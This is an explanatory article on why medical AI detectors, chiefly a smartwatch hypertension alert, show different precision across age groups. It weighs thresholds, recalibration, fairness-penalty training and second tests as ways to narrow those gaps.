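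They then resampled the test images so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease prevalence. The false positive rate for "no finding" moved close to 20 per cent in every group. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the differences between groups remained, and in one collection AUROC was also lower for Black patients. The make-up of the test set therefore explained most of the disparity for "no finding" but not for pleural effusion.

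They also tested each model on the dataset used to train the other. The shifts in error rates depended mostly on the test set, not the model, which is further evidence that the mix of patients was responsible. This swap is a useful check if an evaluator has two models and two datasets, although it could miss a fault that both models share.

To investigate an age gap, the evaluator can match younger and older patients on sex, symptoms, severity and type of scan. The type of scan can matter a good deal. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) describes work by Lotter that reduced a racial difference in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views. If hospitals more often X-ray frail patients in bed, the view could produce an age gap in the same way. Matching patients on view would reveal this cause, but older patients would still get less reliable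 results.

Recalculating for prevalence and checking AUROC can also catch a fault that accuracy would hide. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* used an algorithm to find subgroups in which a model performed unusually well or badly at detecting an enlarged heart. Prevalence in these subgroups ranged from 8 to 61 per cent, which could explain some of the variation in accuracy. But AUROC, which prevalence alone doesn't change, also varied, from 0.67 to 0.89. In one subgroup sensitivity was 98 per cent and specificity only 2 per cent, so the model flagged almost everybody. The paper also treats differences in sensitivity as independent of prevalence. This assumption is too strong, because a model that can recognise a high-risk group from its scans may give everyone in it higher scores.

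The hypertension alert could be doing something similar. Its sensitivity is higher and its specificity lower in older people, which is the pattern expected when scores are higher throughout a group. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the assumed rates imply nearly the same AUROC for both groups, 0.79 for the younger and 0.78 for the older. The watch's scores might overstate older people's risk, or they might be correctly higher because older people have hypertension more often. Calibration curves by age would help distinguish these explanations, but Apple's paper doesn't include them. The FDA summary calls the difference clinically acceptable because older people are at higher risk. Their higher risk may be a good reason to accept more false alarms, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

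### When disease or its mimics look different

A disease can be harder to recognise at one age because its signs are milder or because healthy people have similar signs. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) calls this a presentation disparity. Its examples include breast cancer, which looks different in men and women because their tissue density differs. The timing of diagnosis can also cause such a disparity. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a group that doctors diagnose later, so the disease looks more severe on that group's X-rays.

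To look for this cause, an evaluator compares people of different ages who have equally severe disease, and people of different ages without the disease who have similar conditions. For the watch, an obvious condition that resembles hypertension is elevated blood pressure, which is above normal but below the limit for hypertension. In Apple's study, specificity was 95.3 per cent among people with normal blood pressure and 82.8 per cent among those with elevated blood pressure. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 per cent of younger people without hypertension and 40 per cent of older ones had elevated blood pressure. Overall specificity would then be 93 per cent for the young and 90 per cent for the old, even if the watch worked identically for people with the same blood pressure.

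The published age ratios are harder to explain in this way because Apple had already adjusted for blood pressure. Apple suggests the difference may reflect more advanced disease or higher-risk blood vessels. This is plausible, since the watch measures how blood vessels respond to each heartbeat and arteries stiffen with age. A healthy 70-year-old's pulse could resemble that of a younger person with hypertension. But a model that recognised age from the pulse would produce much the same pattern, so we can't tell from the ratios which explanation is right.

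Equal performance may be impossible when a disease really looks different across groups. Jones and colleagues point out that a disease is not guaranteed to be equally predictable in every group, so they warn against using performance gaps alone as evidence of a biased algorithm.

### Too few patients to learn from

A model may also perform badly at one age because its developers had too few patients of that age. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts:

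error = noise + bias + variance

The difference between two groups' errors is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available measurements. Bias is the error that comes from a model being too simple to fit the group. Variance is the error that comes from which patients happened to be in the training data, and it is usually larger when there are fewer patients.

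The decomposition applies to false positive and false negative rates but not directly to precision (PPV). An evaluator therefore has to apply it to the error rates and then use Bayes' rule to calculate their effect on precision.

Developers can estimate variance by retraining the model on different random samples of the data. To find out whether more patients would help, they can train it on progressively larger samples and plot each group's error rate against the number of patients. Chen and colleagues found that these learning curves fit the form

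error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training patients and δ is the error that would remain however many more there were. Suppose β is 0.5, and the false positive rate among young people falls from 20 per cent with 400 young training patients to 15 per cent with 1,600. The curve is then 2/√n + 0.10. With 6,400 patients the rate would be 12.5 per cent, but no amount of similar data would bring it below 10 per cent. If the older group's curve had already flattened at 5 per cent, the developers would need another measurement or a different kind of model to close the rest of the gap.

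Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate where a curve will flatten while it is still falling steeply. Noise and bias are also difficult to separate. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected error in both without new information or extra bias or variance. Requiring equal error without better measurements may therefore mean making predictions worse for the group with lower error.

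In the labelled training set for the hypertension alert, 23 per cent of the 3,216 participants were aged 60 or over and 40 per cent were under 40. Yet the watch was better at detecting hypertension in the older group, so the training data do not offer a simple explanation for the precision gap. A shortage of older participants might still have contributed to their false alarms, but only learning curves by age could show this.

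### Faulty labels

All the checks so far assume the labels are right. If doctors miss the disease more often in one age group, the missed cases count as healthy, and a detector that correctly flags them appears wrong.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 older people are ill, and a detector with 60 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity flags 240 of them along with 60 healthy people. Its precision is 80 per cent. If the records miss a random quarter of the ill people, only 180 of the 300 flags appear correct, and measured precision falls to 60 per cent. Measured sensitivity is still 60 per cent (180 of the 300 recorded cases), but measured specificity falls to 83 per cent. A detector that mistakes similar conditions for the illness would produce a very similar pattern. A properly calibrated score would also appear to overstate older people's risk by a constant proportion.

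Whether faulty training labels harm one group or everyone depends partly on how easily the model can recognise the group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, relabelled a random 25 per cent of positive patients in one group as negative, trained disease classifiers on the altered data and tested them on the original labels. When they compared age groups, the relabelled patients were aged 60 or over. They found no significant loss of accuracy in datasets where a model's AUROC for telling the groups apart was below 0.9. The mislabelled patients were a small part of the data, and the model mostly learned the correct pattern from the other group. Where the groups were easier to tell apart, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy and the other group was largely unharmed.

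Models can often detect age easily from a medical image. A model could tell whether patients were over or under 60 with an AUROC of about 0.80 from skin images, 0.81 from images of the back of the eye and 0.92 to 0.93 from chest X-rays. Missed diagnoses in older people's training labels are therefore more likely to lower a chest X-ray model's performance for older people specifically. As Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker warned, this drop would not show up in testing if the test labels had the same errors.

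One way to check whether label errors contribute to a gap is to compare how often experts disagree about patients of different ages. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) did this for chest X-rays and found that radiologists generally disagreed little. Disagreement differed more between age groups, which the paper attributes to older patients' higher rate of disease. It concludes that label errors were probably not a major cause of the model's disparities. However, low disagreement is weak evidence that labels are correct, because radiologists can all make the same mistake, for example if they share an expectation about what a young patient is likely to have. A stronger check is to have experts relabel a random sample from each age group without knowing the patients' ages, or to use a separate diagnostic test.

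Labels can differ by age without being wrong. Jones and colleagues describe patients whose CT scans show the same features but who receive different diagnoses because osteoporosis is more likely at some ages. They consider this use of age legitimate, but a model trained on such labels could still perform poorly at a hospital with different diagnostic rules.

They also warn that fair and unfair causes can produce identical data. A dataset may contain few young cases because the disease is rare in the young, as Alzheimer's is, or because doctors seldom look for it in them. No comparison of error rates within the dataset can distinguish the two, so an evaluator has to find out how patients entered the dataset and how doctors diagnosed them.

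### What the best possible model would do

Pfohl and colleagues use such knowledge to work out which differences between groups to expect even from the best possible model. They distinguish several ways groups can differ, and three are especially useful here.

In covariate shift, the groups have different characteristics, but people with the same characteristics have the same risk. For example, older people might have smoked for longer, but people with the same smoking history have the same risk of a lung disease at every age. In label shift, prevalence differs, but ill people produce the same range of signals at every age, and so do healthy people. In presentation shift, prevalence is equal, but the signals of ill or healthy people differ by age.

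| Difference between age groups | Best model without access to age | Best model with access to age |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Calibrated within groups | Calibrated within groups |
| Label shift | Equal error rates, but generally not calibrated within groups | Calibrated within groups, but generally unequal error rates |
| Presentation shift | Neither property guaranteed | Calibrated within groups, but generally unequal error rates |

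Under covariate shift, error rates generally differ too, whether or not the model has access to age. None of these settings guarantees equal precision, so a precision gap is poor evidence that developers could have built a better model.

Hypertension seems to combine label shift and presentation shift, because prevalence differs by age and an older person's pulse probably looks different. Unequal error rates do not prove presentation shift, because a model that could infer age from the pulse would also have them under label shift alone.

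Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison to test such explanations. The evaluator chooses a variable that might explain the gap, such as disease status, the patient's measurements or the model's score. The evaluator then weights the whole population so that this variable has the same distribution as in one age group, and recalculates precision. If the weighted precision matches that group's actual precision, the variable can explain why the group differs from the population.

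This example uses equal numbers of people under 30 and people aged 60 or over, with the error rates assumed above for the hypertension alert. Weighting everyone to the younger group's 14 per cent prevalence gives a precision of 45 per cent, 3 points below that group's actual 48 per cent. Weighting everyone to the older group's 45 per cent prevalence gives 81 per cent, 6 points above that group's actual 75 per cent. Both differences would be zero if the two groups had the same error rates, so prevalence does not explain the whole gap.

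Controlling for the score tests whether patients with the same score have the same risk at every age. If they do, the precision gap comes from differences in how scores are distributed within each age group, which is the infra-marginality problem. Controlling for patients' measurements instead tests whether patients of different ages with the same measurements have the same outcomes and scores.

The method worked broadly as predicted in simulations with 20,000 test cases for each setting. Pfohl and colleagues also applied it to US census data, where people's recorded characteristics explained more of the racial differences in predicting income than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. They did not test it on a medical detector or on age groups. The method needs representative data, so verification bias can invalidate the comparison.

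A poorly fitted model can pass the test. Suppose the training data included few people over 80, and the model underestimates the risk of anyone with readings typical of that age. Weighting by those readings compares people over 80 with younger people who have the same readings and get the same bad predictions. The difference disappears, so the readings seem to explain it. But a better model might have reduced it. Weighting by score has a similar weakness, because an app that showed everyone the average risk for their age would pass. Learning curves or a comparison with a more flexible model can reveal the poor fit.

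Weighting by the measurements themselves becomes uninformative when they reveal a person's age. If no younger patient has a chest X-ray like an 80-year-old's, the weighted population consists almost entirely of 80-year-olds, and the evaluator ends up comparing their precision with itself. The measurements would then seem to explain almost any age gap. Chest X-rays come fairly close to this case, so an evaluator who controls for the whole image should first check how well a model can predict age from it.

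## Ways to narrow a gap and what each costs

Changing a threshold is the easiest way to narrow a precision gap because it requires no new data or retraining. The hypertension alert software averages a wearer's risk scores over 30 days and sends an alert if the average reaches a threshold, which is the same for everyone. Apple chose this threshold to keep false alarms rare. It could set a separate one for each age group, but raising a threshold removes true alerts along with false ones.

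### A separate threshold for each age group

The number of true alerts lost depends on the distribution of scores, which Apple's paper doesn't give. This example assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width, with an average of 0 for healthy people and d for ill people. It also assumes the same curves at every age, in line with Cohen and colleagues' use of equal error rates. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, a threshold t gives

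false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

sensitivity = 1 − Φ(t − d)

The watch's false positive rate of 7.7 per cent and sensitivity of 41.2 per cent imply that t is 1.43 and d is 1.20. To find the threshold for a chosen PPV, an evaluator adjusts t and recalculates PPV with Bayes' rule until it reaches the chosen value. The table shows three ways to reach predictive parity.

| Thresholds | PPV, under 30 | Sensitivity, under 30 | Healthy flagged, under 30 | PPV, 60 or over | Sensitivity, 60 or over | Healthy flagged, 60 or over |
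|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 47% | 41% | 7.7% | 81% | 41% | 7.7% |
| Higher for the young | 81% | 4% | 0.1% | 81% | 41% | 7.7% |
| Lower for the old | 47% | 41% | 7.7% | 47% | 99.7% | 94% |
| Both moved | 60% | 22% | 2.4% | 60% | 87% | 48% |

Raising the young group's threshold far enough to close the precision gap cuts sensitivity from 41 to about 4 per cent. Among 10,000 people under 30, false alarms would fall from 662 to 12, but true alerts would fall from 577 to 53. The watch would miss 1,347 of the 1,400 people with hypertension. Its accuracy, the share of all wearers it classifies correctly, would still rise from 85 to 86 per cent, because most young people are healthy and the watch would rarely flag them. A manufacturer that looked only at accuracy and the precision gap would see both improve.

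This result doesn't depend much on the two groups having equal error rates. With the unequal rates assumed in the previous section, raising young people's precision to the older group's 75 per cent would cut their sensitivity from 34 to about 5 per cent.

Lowering the older group's threshold closes the precision gap only if the watch flags 94 per cent of healthy older people. The alert would then go to 96 per cent of all older wearers and give them almost no information. An earlier example reached the same precision by flagging 38 per cent of healthy older people, but it held sensitivity at 41 per cent. In practice, lowering the threshold raises sensitivity as well as the false positive rate.

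### When thresholds are the best way to reach parity

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, asked which classifier does least harm among those with exactly equal precision. They define the cost of errors as

cost = c × P(false positive) + (1 − c) × P(false negative)

where c is between 0 and 1 and is higher when false positives matter more. With no fairness requirement, the best rule is to flag everyone whose risk is above c, so c is the same as the threshold risk used earlier to calculate net benefit.

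Their theorem has a condition that evaluators can check. Suppose a detector flags everyone whose risk is above a cutoff c. If its precision in every group is at least as high as the highest prevalence in any group, then the best classifiers with predictive parity all use group thresholds. They flag the people at highest risk in each group, with a cutoff that can differ between groups.

The condition matters because changing the threshold can't lower a group's precision below its prevalence. Flagging everybody gives a precision equal to prevalence, and any higher threshold gives at least that. The minimum for older wearers is therefore 45 per cent. In the bell-curve example, flagging everyone with a risk above 20 per cent gives young people a precision of only 37 per cent, which is below that minimum, so the condition fails. It holds if c is about 29 per cent or more.

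When this condition fails, the only way to lower older people's precision to the younger group's level is to pass over some of those at highest risk. For example, if half of 100 older people have a 70 per cent risk and half have a 20 per cent risk, flagging all 100 gives a precision of 45 per cent. To lower that to 36 per cent, a detector could flag everyone at 20 per cent risk but only 24 of the 50 at 70 per cent. Zeng and colleagues prove that such a rule can have a lower overall loss from errors than any set of thresholds if the group with lower prevalence is a large enough share of the population. They describe passing over higher-risk people as unfairness within a group and recommend a different fairness criterion when the condition fails.

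Their algorithm estimates each person's risk, checks the condition, and then searches for the thresholds that equalise precision with the least loss of performance. In their main simulations, where prevalence was 20 per cent in one group and between 20 and 60 per cent in the other, parity lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. That is encouraging, but the watch example shows that accuracy can stay high even when a detector stops finding cases. The tests on real data used datasets of incomes, reoffending and photographs of faces, none of them medical.

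### Age-adjusted thresholds for blood clots

Doctors already use age-specific thresholds for D-dimer, a protein fragment left when the body breaks down a clot. A low level helps rule out a clot, and a high one leads to a scan. But D-dimer rises with age even in people without a clot. *Raising the D-dimer bar* describes a 2013 analysis of 12,497 patients, in which the usual threshold of 500 micrograms per litre had a specificity of 66.8 per cent in patients under 50 and 14.7 per cent in those over 80.

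The age-adjusted rule sets the threshold at 10 times the patient's age from age 50, so the threshold for an 80-year-old is 800. In the same analysis, the rule raised specificity in the over-80s to 35.2 per cent and kept sensitivity above 97 per cent at all ages.

*Age-Adjusted D-Dimer Cutoff Levels to Rule Out Deep Vein Thrombosis* (Le Gal, Robert-Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on 3,205 emergency patients with a suspected clot in the leg. Doctors sent patients straight for a scan if their symptoms and history made a clot likely, and used the D-dimer test for the other 2,169. Of these, 161 had a level between 500 and their age-adjusted threshold, so the old rule would have flagged them and the new one did not. None was found to have a clot in the next three months (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 2.3 per cent).

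The oldest patients benefited most. Among those aged 75 or over, the number with a negative result rose from 33 to 99 of 379 (9 to 26 per cent). None of the extra 66 had a clot, so the change removed only false alarms, and precision in this age group rose by nearly a quarter of its previous value. But 66 patients are too few to establish whether the change is safe at that age. The Wilson interval for missed clots among them reaches 5.5 per cent, well above 3 per cent, the trial's accepted upper limit for the whole group of 161.

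Studies of clots in the lungs suggest that adjusting the D-dimer cutoff for age leads to few additional missed clots. In *Deep vein thrombosis and pulmonary embolism*, which evaluated one brand of D-dimer test, age adjustment increased the number of missed lung clots from 1 to 5 among 775 patients, giving a sensitivity of 93.7 per cent. *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* describes pooled data on more than 20,000 patients, in which the predicted rate of missed clots under the age-adjusted rule was between 0.76 and 1.1 per cent. But Manners, Saad and Raye say in *Retrospective Single‐Centre Evaluation of Alternative D‐Dimer Thresholds* that missed cases and a lack of follow-up at their hospital prevented any conclusion about safety.

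The adjustment works because it offsets a rise in D-dimer unrelated to clots. The gap in the hypertension alert comes mainly from prevalence, so young people have no similar excess of false alarms that a higher threshold could remove. Even where there is an excess, a higher threshold doesn't guarantee a good result. The troponin test produces excess false alarms after the age of 75, but the stricter threshold described earlier raised precision in that age group by only about 9 points and missed half of the heart attacks.

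### Recalibrating the score

Recalibration corrects the risk attached to each score, so it suits a score that overstates or understates risk at some ages. Developers take patients with known outcomes and fit a formula such as this one separately for each age group:

ln(risk/(1 − risk)) = a + b × ln(score/(1 − score))

If older patients who score about 22 per cent really have a 12 per cent risk, the corrected score will be close to 12 per cent. If b is positive, patients in the same age group stay in the same order, so AUROC within the group doesn't change and the correction affects alerts in the same way as moving the group's threshold.

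In the bell-curve example, a wearer whose score is exactly at the watch's single threshold has a risk of hypertension of about 30 per cent if they are under 30 and 69 per cent if they are 60 or over. A 65-year-old with a 60 per cent risk therefore gets no alert, but a 25-year-old with a 35 per cent risk does.

Suppose Apple converted scores into risks by age and sent an alert to everyone above 20 per cent. Sensitivity would rise to 60 per cent for the young and 94 per cent for the old. Precision would fall to 37 and 54 per cent, and the precision gap would shrink from 34 points to 18. False alarms would rise to 17 per cent of healthy young people and 65 per cent of healthy older people, but people with the same risk would get the same decision about whether to send an alert.

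Recalibrating by age can leave errors in narrower groups, such as older women from one ethnic minority. Multicalibration calibrates predictions for many overlapping groups at once. Its algorithm searches for a group and a range of scores where the average prediction differs from the observed rate by more than a chosen tolerance. It shifts those predictions to remove the difference, then repeats the search until it finds none. *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda et al., 2021) applied this method to established risk scores for heart disease and fractures, using the records of more than a million patients. Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many subgroups, and the algorithm removed most of the variation in calibration between them.

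Multicalibration doesn't equalise precision, because the distribution of risk above the threshold can still differ between age groups. It also needs enough patients in each group, or it will adjust the scores to fit random variation.

### Adding age or better measurements

A model with age as an input can do much of the recalibration itself. It can also learn that the same pulse pattern means different things at 25 and 65, which may help it rank people within each age group. The FDA clearance already allows Apple to add demographic data to the model and change the logic for sending alerts if it shows that the new version performs no worse than the original.

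However, age can't separate ill 25-year-olds from healthy ones, so the watch needs a more informative signal to do that. To reach 81 per cent precision among young people at the present sensitivity, it would need an AUROC of about 0.91 in that group, compared with 0.80 in the bell-curve example. That is a large improvement, but no other change in this example removes false alarms without missing more cases.

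In *Fairer AI in ophthalmology via implicit fairness learning*, Tan, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to get more information from existing images by training a model to recognise 67 visible features of the retina, such as signs of damage, as well as 38 eye diseases. They reasoned that the link between a feature and a disease depends less on age than the overall look of an eye does. They divided patients by age in four ways, and each time the average disparity between age groups was lower than with a model trained on the diseases alone. For example, it fell from 44.3 to 31.9 per cent in one division and from 24.4 to 15.4 per cent in another.

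Performance also improved for both men and women, so the gap didn't narrow simply because the model got worse. But the gains were uneven. Among patients in their forties, average precision (a summary of the precision–recall curve) rose from 58.3 to 71.9 per cent for cataract and fell from 74.3 to 67.3 per cent for epiretinal membrane, a layer of scar tissue on the retina. Some age-and-disease groups were probably very small, since many scored exactly 100 per cent. Average precision also varies with prevalence.

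### More patients from the weaker group

Collecting more data suits a group whose learning curve is still falling. The previous section's curve for false positives among young people implies a precision of 39 per cent with 1,600 young training patients and 44 per cent with 6,400, if prevalence is 14 per cent and sensitivity stays at 60 per cent. Under these assumptions, adding more young patients could never raise precision above 49 per cent.

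The extra 4,800 patients would thus raise precision by less than 5 points. Unlike a higher threshold, they would not increase the number of missed cases, and they might also improve sensitivity.

### Fairness penalties during training

Developers can also add a penalty for unfairness to a model's training objective. Most such penalties target error rates or the model's use of age rather than precision.

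Adversarial debiasing trains two networks together. One predicts the disease, and the other, the adversary, predicts the patient's age group from the first network's internal representation. The first network learns to predict the disease well and to make the adversary fail. If this succeeded completely, alerts would be equally common at every age, which is statistical parity. A detector that flagged 20 per cent of people under 30 could be at most 70 per cent precise for them, because only 14 per cent of them have hypertension.

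Yata and colleagues used this method in the diabetes study described earlier. The adversary still predicted the right age group for 62 per cent of patients, so the model still contained some information about age. In the main test set, the model found seven of the nine women over 50 with diabetes, two more than the baseline, and nine of the 16 under 30, one fewer than the baseline. The gap between the highest and lowest sensitivity therefore widened from 10 to 22 percentage points.

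Precision changed in the same direction. The study's counts give these figures:

| Age | Baseline PPV | PPV after debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 10/19 = 53% | 9/18 = 50% |
| 30 to 50 | 19/28 = 68% | 19/31 = 61% |
| Over 50 | 5/8 = 63% | 7/9 = 78% |

The largest precision gap grew from 15 to 28 points, but the interval for the 28-point gap runs from −11 to 54, so the data don't show that debiasing widened the gap. Across five other splits of the data, the average sensitivity gap fell from 33 to 30 points, with a standard deviation of about 27. The comparison is also weaker because the baseline was a logistic regression rather than a neural network without the adversary, and because Yata and colleagues chose the penalty strength using the test set.

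Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*. In each small batch of training patients, their own method finds the group whose ill members have the lowest average score and adds a penalty if those ill patients score below healthy patients from any group. It also finds the group whose healthy members have the highest average score and adds a penalty if they score above ill patients from any group.

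They compared it with ordinary training and five other methods at detecting glaucoma in 3,300 retinal maps and three possible findings in 82,282 chest X-rays. They calculated sensitivity and the false positive rate for each age group, then divided the lowest value of each measure by the highest. The disparity in the table is 1 minus the average of these two ratios, so 0 means equalized odds.

| Method | What it does in training | Age disparity, retina | Change in AUROC, retina | Age disparity, chest | Change in AUROC, chest |
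|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Minimises average error | 0.402 | | 0.335 | |
| FairBatch | Adjusts the mix of groups in each batch | 0.418 | −0.028 | 0.239 | −0.009 |
| GDRO | Gives the worst-served group more weight | 0.345 | −0.011 | 0.201 | −0.008 |
| JTT | Gives misclassified patients more weight | 0.314 | −0.061 | 0.192 | −0.015 |
| Adversarial training | Hides the patient's group | 0.370 | −0.008 | 0.216 | −0.010 |
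| FaMI | Weakens the statistical link between image features and group | 0.258 | −0.061 | 0.208 | −0.022 |
| Worst-group penalty | Penalises the most extreme group errors | 0.269 | −0.006 | 0.153 | −0.007 |

The worst-group penalty has the best trade-off, cutting age disparity by a third on the retinal maps and by more than half on the chest X-rays with a small loss of AUROC. FaMI reduced age disparity slightly more on the retinal maps but lost ten times as much AUROC. These results are good evidence that training can bring error rates closer together.

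Kurian and colleagues don't report precision. A training penalty that gave both age groups the same error rates could widen a precision gap. Under the previous section's assumptions, it would widen the watch's gap from 26.5 to about 34 points. Developers who want to narrow a precision gap should therefore measure precision after applying such a penalty.

### A second test for flagged patients

A health service can leave the detector unchanged, retest the people it flags and treat only those who test positive again. A second positive result multiplies the odds of disease after the alert by the second test's likelihood ratio. Suppose the second test is a cuff test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, which gives a ratio of 9, and its errors are unrelated to the watch's. Precision after both tests is then 89 per cent for people under 30 and 98 per cent for those aged 60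 or over, so the gap falls from 34 percentage points to 9.

The combined sensitivity falls from 41 to 37 per cent in both groups. For young people, this is far better than the 4 per cent that a higher threshold would leave. The burden falls on the people who take the second test. The service would test 2.4 flagged people under 30 to confirm one case, compared with 1.4 aged 60 or over.

Adam Bress, quoted by University of Utah Health, recommends following an alert with a careful cuff measurement in the clinic, then considering measurements outside the clinic. So for hypertension, the precision gap mostly affects who goes through a week of readings and worry, and should have little effect on who ends up on medication.

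A second test needs to make different mistakes from the first, so waiting for the watch to send another alert would help much less. The FDA summary gives a specificity of 86.4 per cent over six separate 30-day periods, so about 14 per cent of healthy people had at least one false alarm in that time. If false alarms occurred at random in each period, about 38 per cent would have had one. The same people probably tend to get repeated false alarms, perhaps because something about their pulse resembles hypertension.

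Adding a second test suits gaps caused by differences in prevalence, provided the test is cheap, safe and accurate at every age. It is less attractive when the next step is a biopsy. If the test is unreliable in one age group, it could also create a new gap.

### The levelling-down objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the levelling-down objection in *Equality or Priority?* (1995): if equality is good in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, even though it would help nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply the objection to classifiers in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that fairness methods often level down by making better-off groups worse off, and sometimes harm every group.

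Changes in precision can make levelling down look like levelling up, and vice versa. Raising the threshold for young wearers increases their precision to 81 per cent and changes nothing for older wearers, but young wearers lose 524 true alerts per 10,000 in exchange for 650 fewer false ones. If a false alarm does a quarter as much harm as a true alert does good, their net benefit falls from 0.04 to less than 0.01. Lowering the threshold for older wearers reduces their precision, but with the same weights it nearly doubles their net benefit, because it comes close to the earlier policy of measuring everybody.

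Hardt and his co-authors argued that a maker that has to close a gap has a reason to improve the detector for the group it serves badly. This argument is persuasive only if the maker has no easier option. Changing a threshold takes almost no effort, while developing a better sensor may take years, so a rule that requires equal precision should also set a minimum sensitivity for each group.

Another reply is that when resources are short, taking something from one group can help the other. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients in each age group and can follow up only a fixed number of alerts. Raising the young group's threshold to reach 81 per cent precision would free 1,174 appointments. If the clinic gave them to the older people with the next-highest scores, it would find about 739 more cases among the old but miss 524 that it would have found among the young. This isn't levelling down,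 because the older group gains and the clinic finds 215 more cases overall. But people under 30 would lose nine-tenths of their true alerts, and a clinic that cares most about catching hypertension early might reasonably refuse the exchange.

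## Deciding on deployment and monitoring precision by age

If a maker can't close its detector's precision gap without missing more cases, it can release the detector for all ages, restrict it to some ages, change what happens after a flag, tell users how reliable a flag is at their age, or withhold the detector. It can combine several of these choices, but each needs different evidence.

### Release, restriction and withholding

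The case for releasing a detector to an age group depends mainly on that group's own results. The minimum standard worked out earlier requires at least 20 per cent of a group's alerts to be correct. Lin's confidence interval for precision in people under 30 starts at 39 per cent, well above that minimum. This supports releasing the alert to young people, even though it is much more reliable for older people.

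Restricting alerts by age makes sense where they do more harm than good, or where nobody has tested them. With the watch's likelihood ratio of 5.35, precision drops below 20 per cent if fewer than about 4.5 per cent of a group have undiagnosed hypertension. Before offering the alert to teenagers, a maker would need to know how common undiagnosed hypertension is among them and whether the watch works as well at that age.

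The FDA cleared the alert for adults aged 22 or over with no diagnosis of hypertension, and PMDA approved it in November 2025 with the same age limit. Neither agency gives precision as the reason. The FDA treats patients under 22 as children when it regulates devices, so the limit probably reflects that convention. Raising it to 30 would spare 662 of every 10,000 people in their twenties a false alarm, but 577 would no longer get a true one.

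Apple set minimum standards for the study in advance, which according to PMDA were a sensitivity of 30 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent for all participants together. A watch that only just met them would have a likelihood ratio of 3. If error rates were the same at every age, its alerts would be correct 33 per cent of the time for people under 30 and 71 per cent for those aged 60 or over, so the standards would have kept precision above 20 per cent in both groups. But a watch can meet a pooled standard overall and still miss it in one group. On the rates assumed earlier to fit the published ratios, specificity among older participants was about 86 per cent, which is below the standard.

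A maker can also keep the alert and vary the advice that follows it by age. The maker might advise a 25-year-old to take a week of home readings before booking an appointment, and a 65-year-old to take readings whether or not an alert appears. This approach requires a second test that is accurate at every age, and evidence that people complete it. In the Japanese study of heart-rhythm alerts described earlier, fewer than a quarter of the people who got an alert reported visiting a clinic because of it.

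Withholding a detector is the right choice if its precision is too low at every age, or if a flag leads straight to a risky treatment and there are too few flagged patients to estimate precision. A hospital that is unsure can run the detector for some months with its flags hidden from staff, then compare the flags with later diagnoses. It would still have to arrange reference tests for the flagged patients, or undiagnosed cases would count as false alarms.

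### Telling people what an alert means at their age

The hypertension alert is available without a prescription, so no doctor has to explain it to the wearer first. According to the FDA summary, the iPhone app includes educational materials and a history of alerts, which would be a natural place to show precision by age. Everyone gets the same approved warning that the absence of an alert doesn't rule out hypertension, although the risk of having hypertension without an alert is about 10 per cent for people under 30 and 34 per cent for those aged 60 or over.

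Counts are probably the clearest way to present these risks. For example, the app could tell a 25-year-old that about 47 of every 100 people under 30 who get this alert have high blood pressure. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors to work out the chance of disease after a positive test. The doctors were right 10 per cent of the time when the problem used probabilities and 46 per cent of the time when it used counts. Even with counts, more than half of the answers were wrong, so it is better to give people the result than the numbers needed to calculate it.

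The maker should also publish the counts by age, because other people introduce errors when they summarise a study. Lin's article for family doctors says that the watch identified 214 of 585 people with hypertension, but the correct number is 241. A doctor who recalculated sensitivity from the article would get 37 per cent instead of 41.

A figure for each age group needs a range and a description of the people it applies to. The 47 per cent estimate is for Americans under 30 with no diagnosis of hypertension, and was calculated by assuming that the watch works equally well at every age. Showing it without that information would make it look more certain than it is.

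As a condition of approval in Japan, PMDA requires Apple to work with academic societies and take steps to ensure that users and health professionals understand the product's characteristics and its place in care. The agency also consulted experts about the information to provide after launch. The condition is a stronger commitment than a warning in the instructions, but it doesn't mention age or predictive values. Apple could arguably meet it while publishing only the pooled PPV of 70.8 per cent.

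### How precision changes in use

That pooled figure may also be too high for a Japanese doctor. The study followed American guidelines and counted an average home reading of 130/80 or above as hypertension, whereas Japanese guidelines use 135/85. The published sensitivities imply that about 151 of the 340 people flagged in Apple's main analysis had stage 2 hypertension, meaning 140/90 or above. Under the Japanese definition, precision in the study would therefore have been between 44 and 71 per cent.

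Local prevalence matters as much as the definition. If 5 per cent of the young people at a university clinic had undiagnosed hypertension, 22 per cent of their alerts would be correct, compared with 64 per cent if 25 per cent had it. A clinic that roughly knows its own prevalence can use Bayes' rule to estimate its precision before it sees any alerts.

A successful detector also lowers the prevalence among the people who keep using it. The hypertension alert is for people without a diagnosis, so wearers should stop using it once a doctor confirms the condition. If every correctly flagged wearer did so, prevalence among the remaining wearers would drop from 14 to 9 per cent in the younger group and from 45 to 32 per cent in the older one. If error rates stayed the same, the precision of later alerts would be 34 per cent in the younger group and 72 per cent in the older one.

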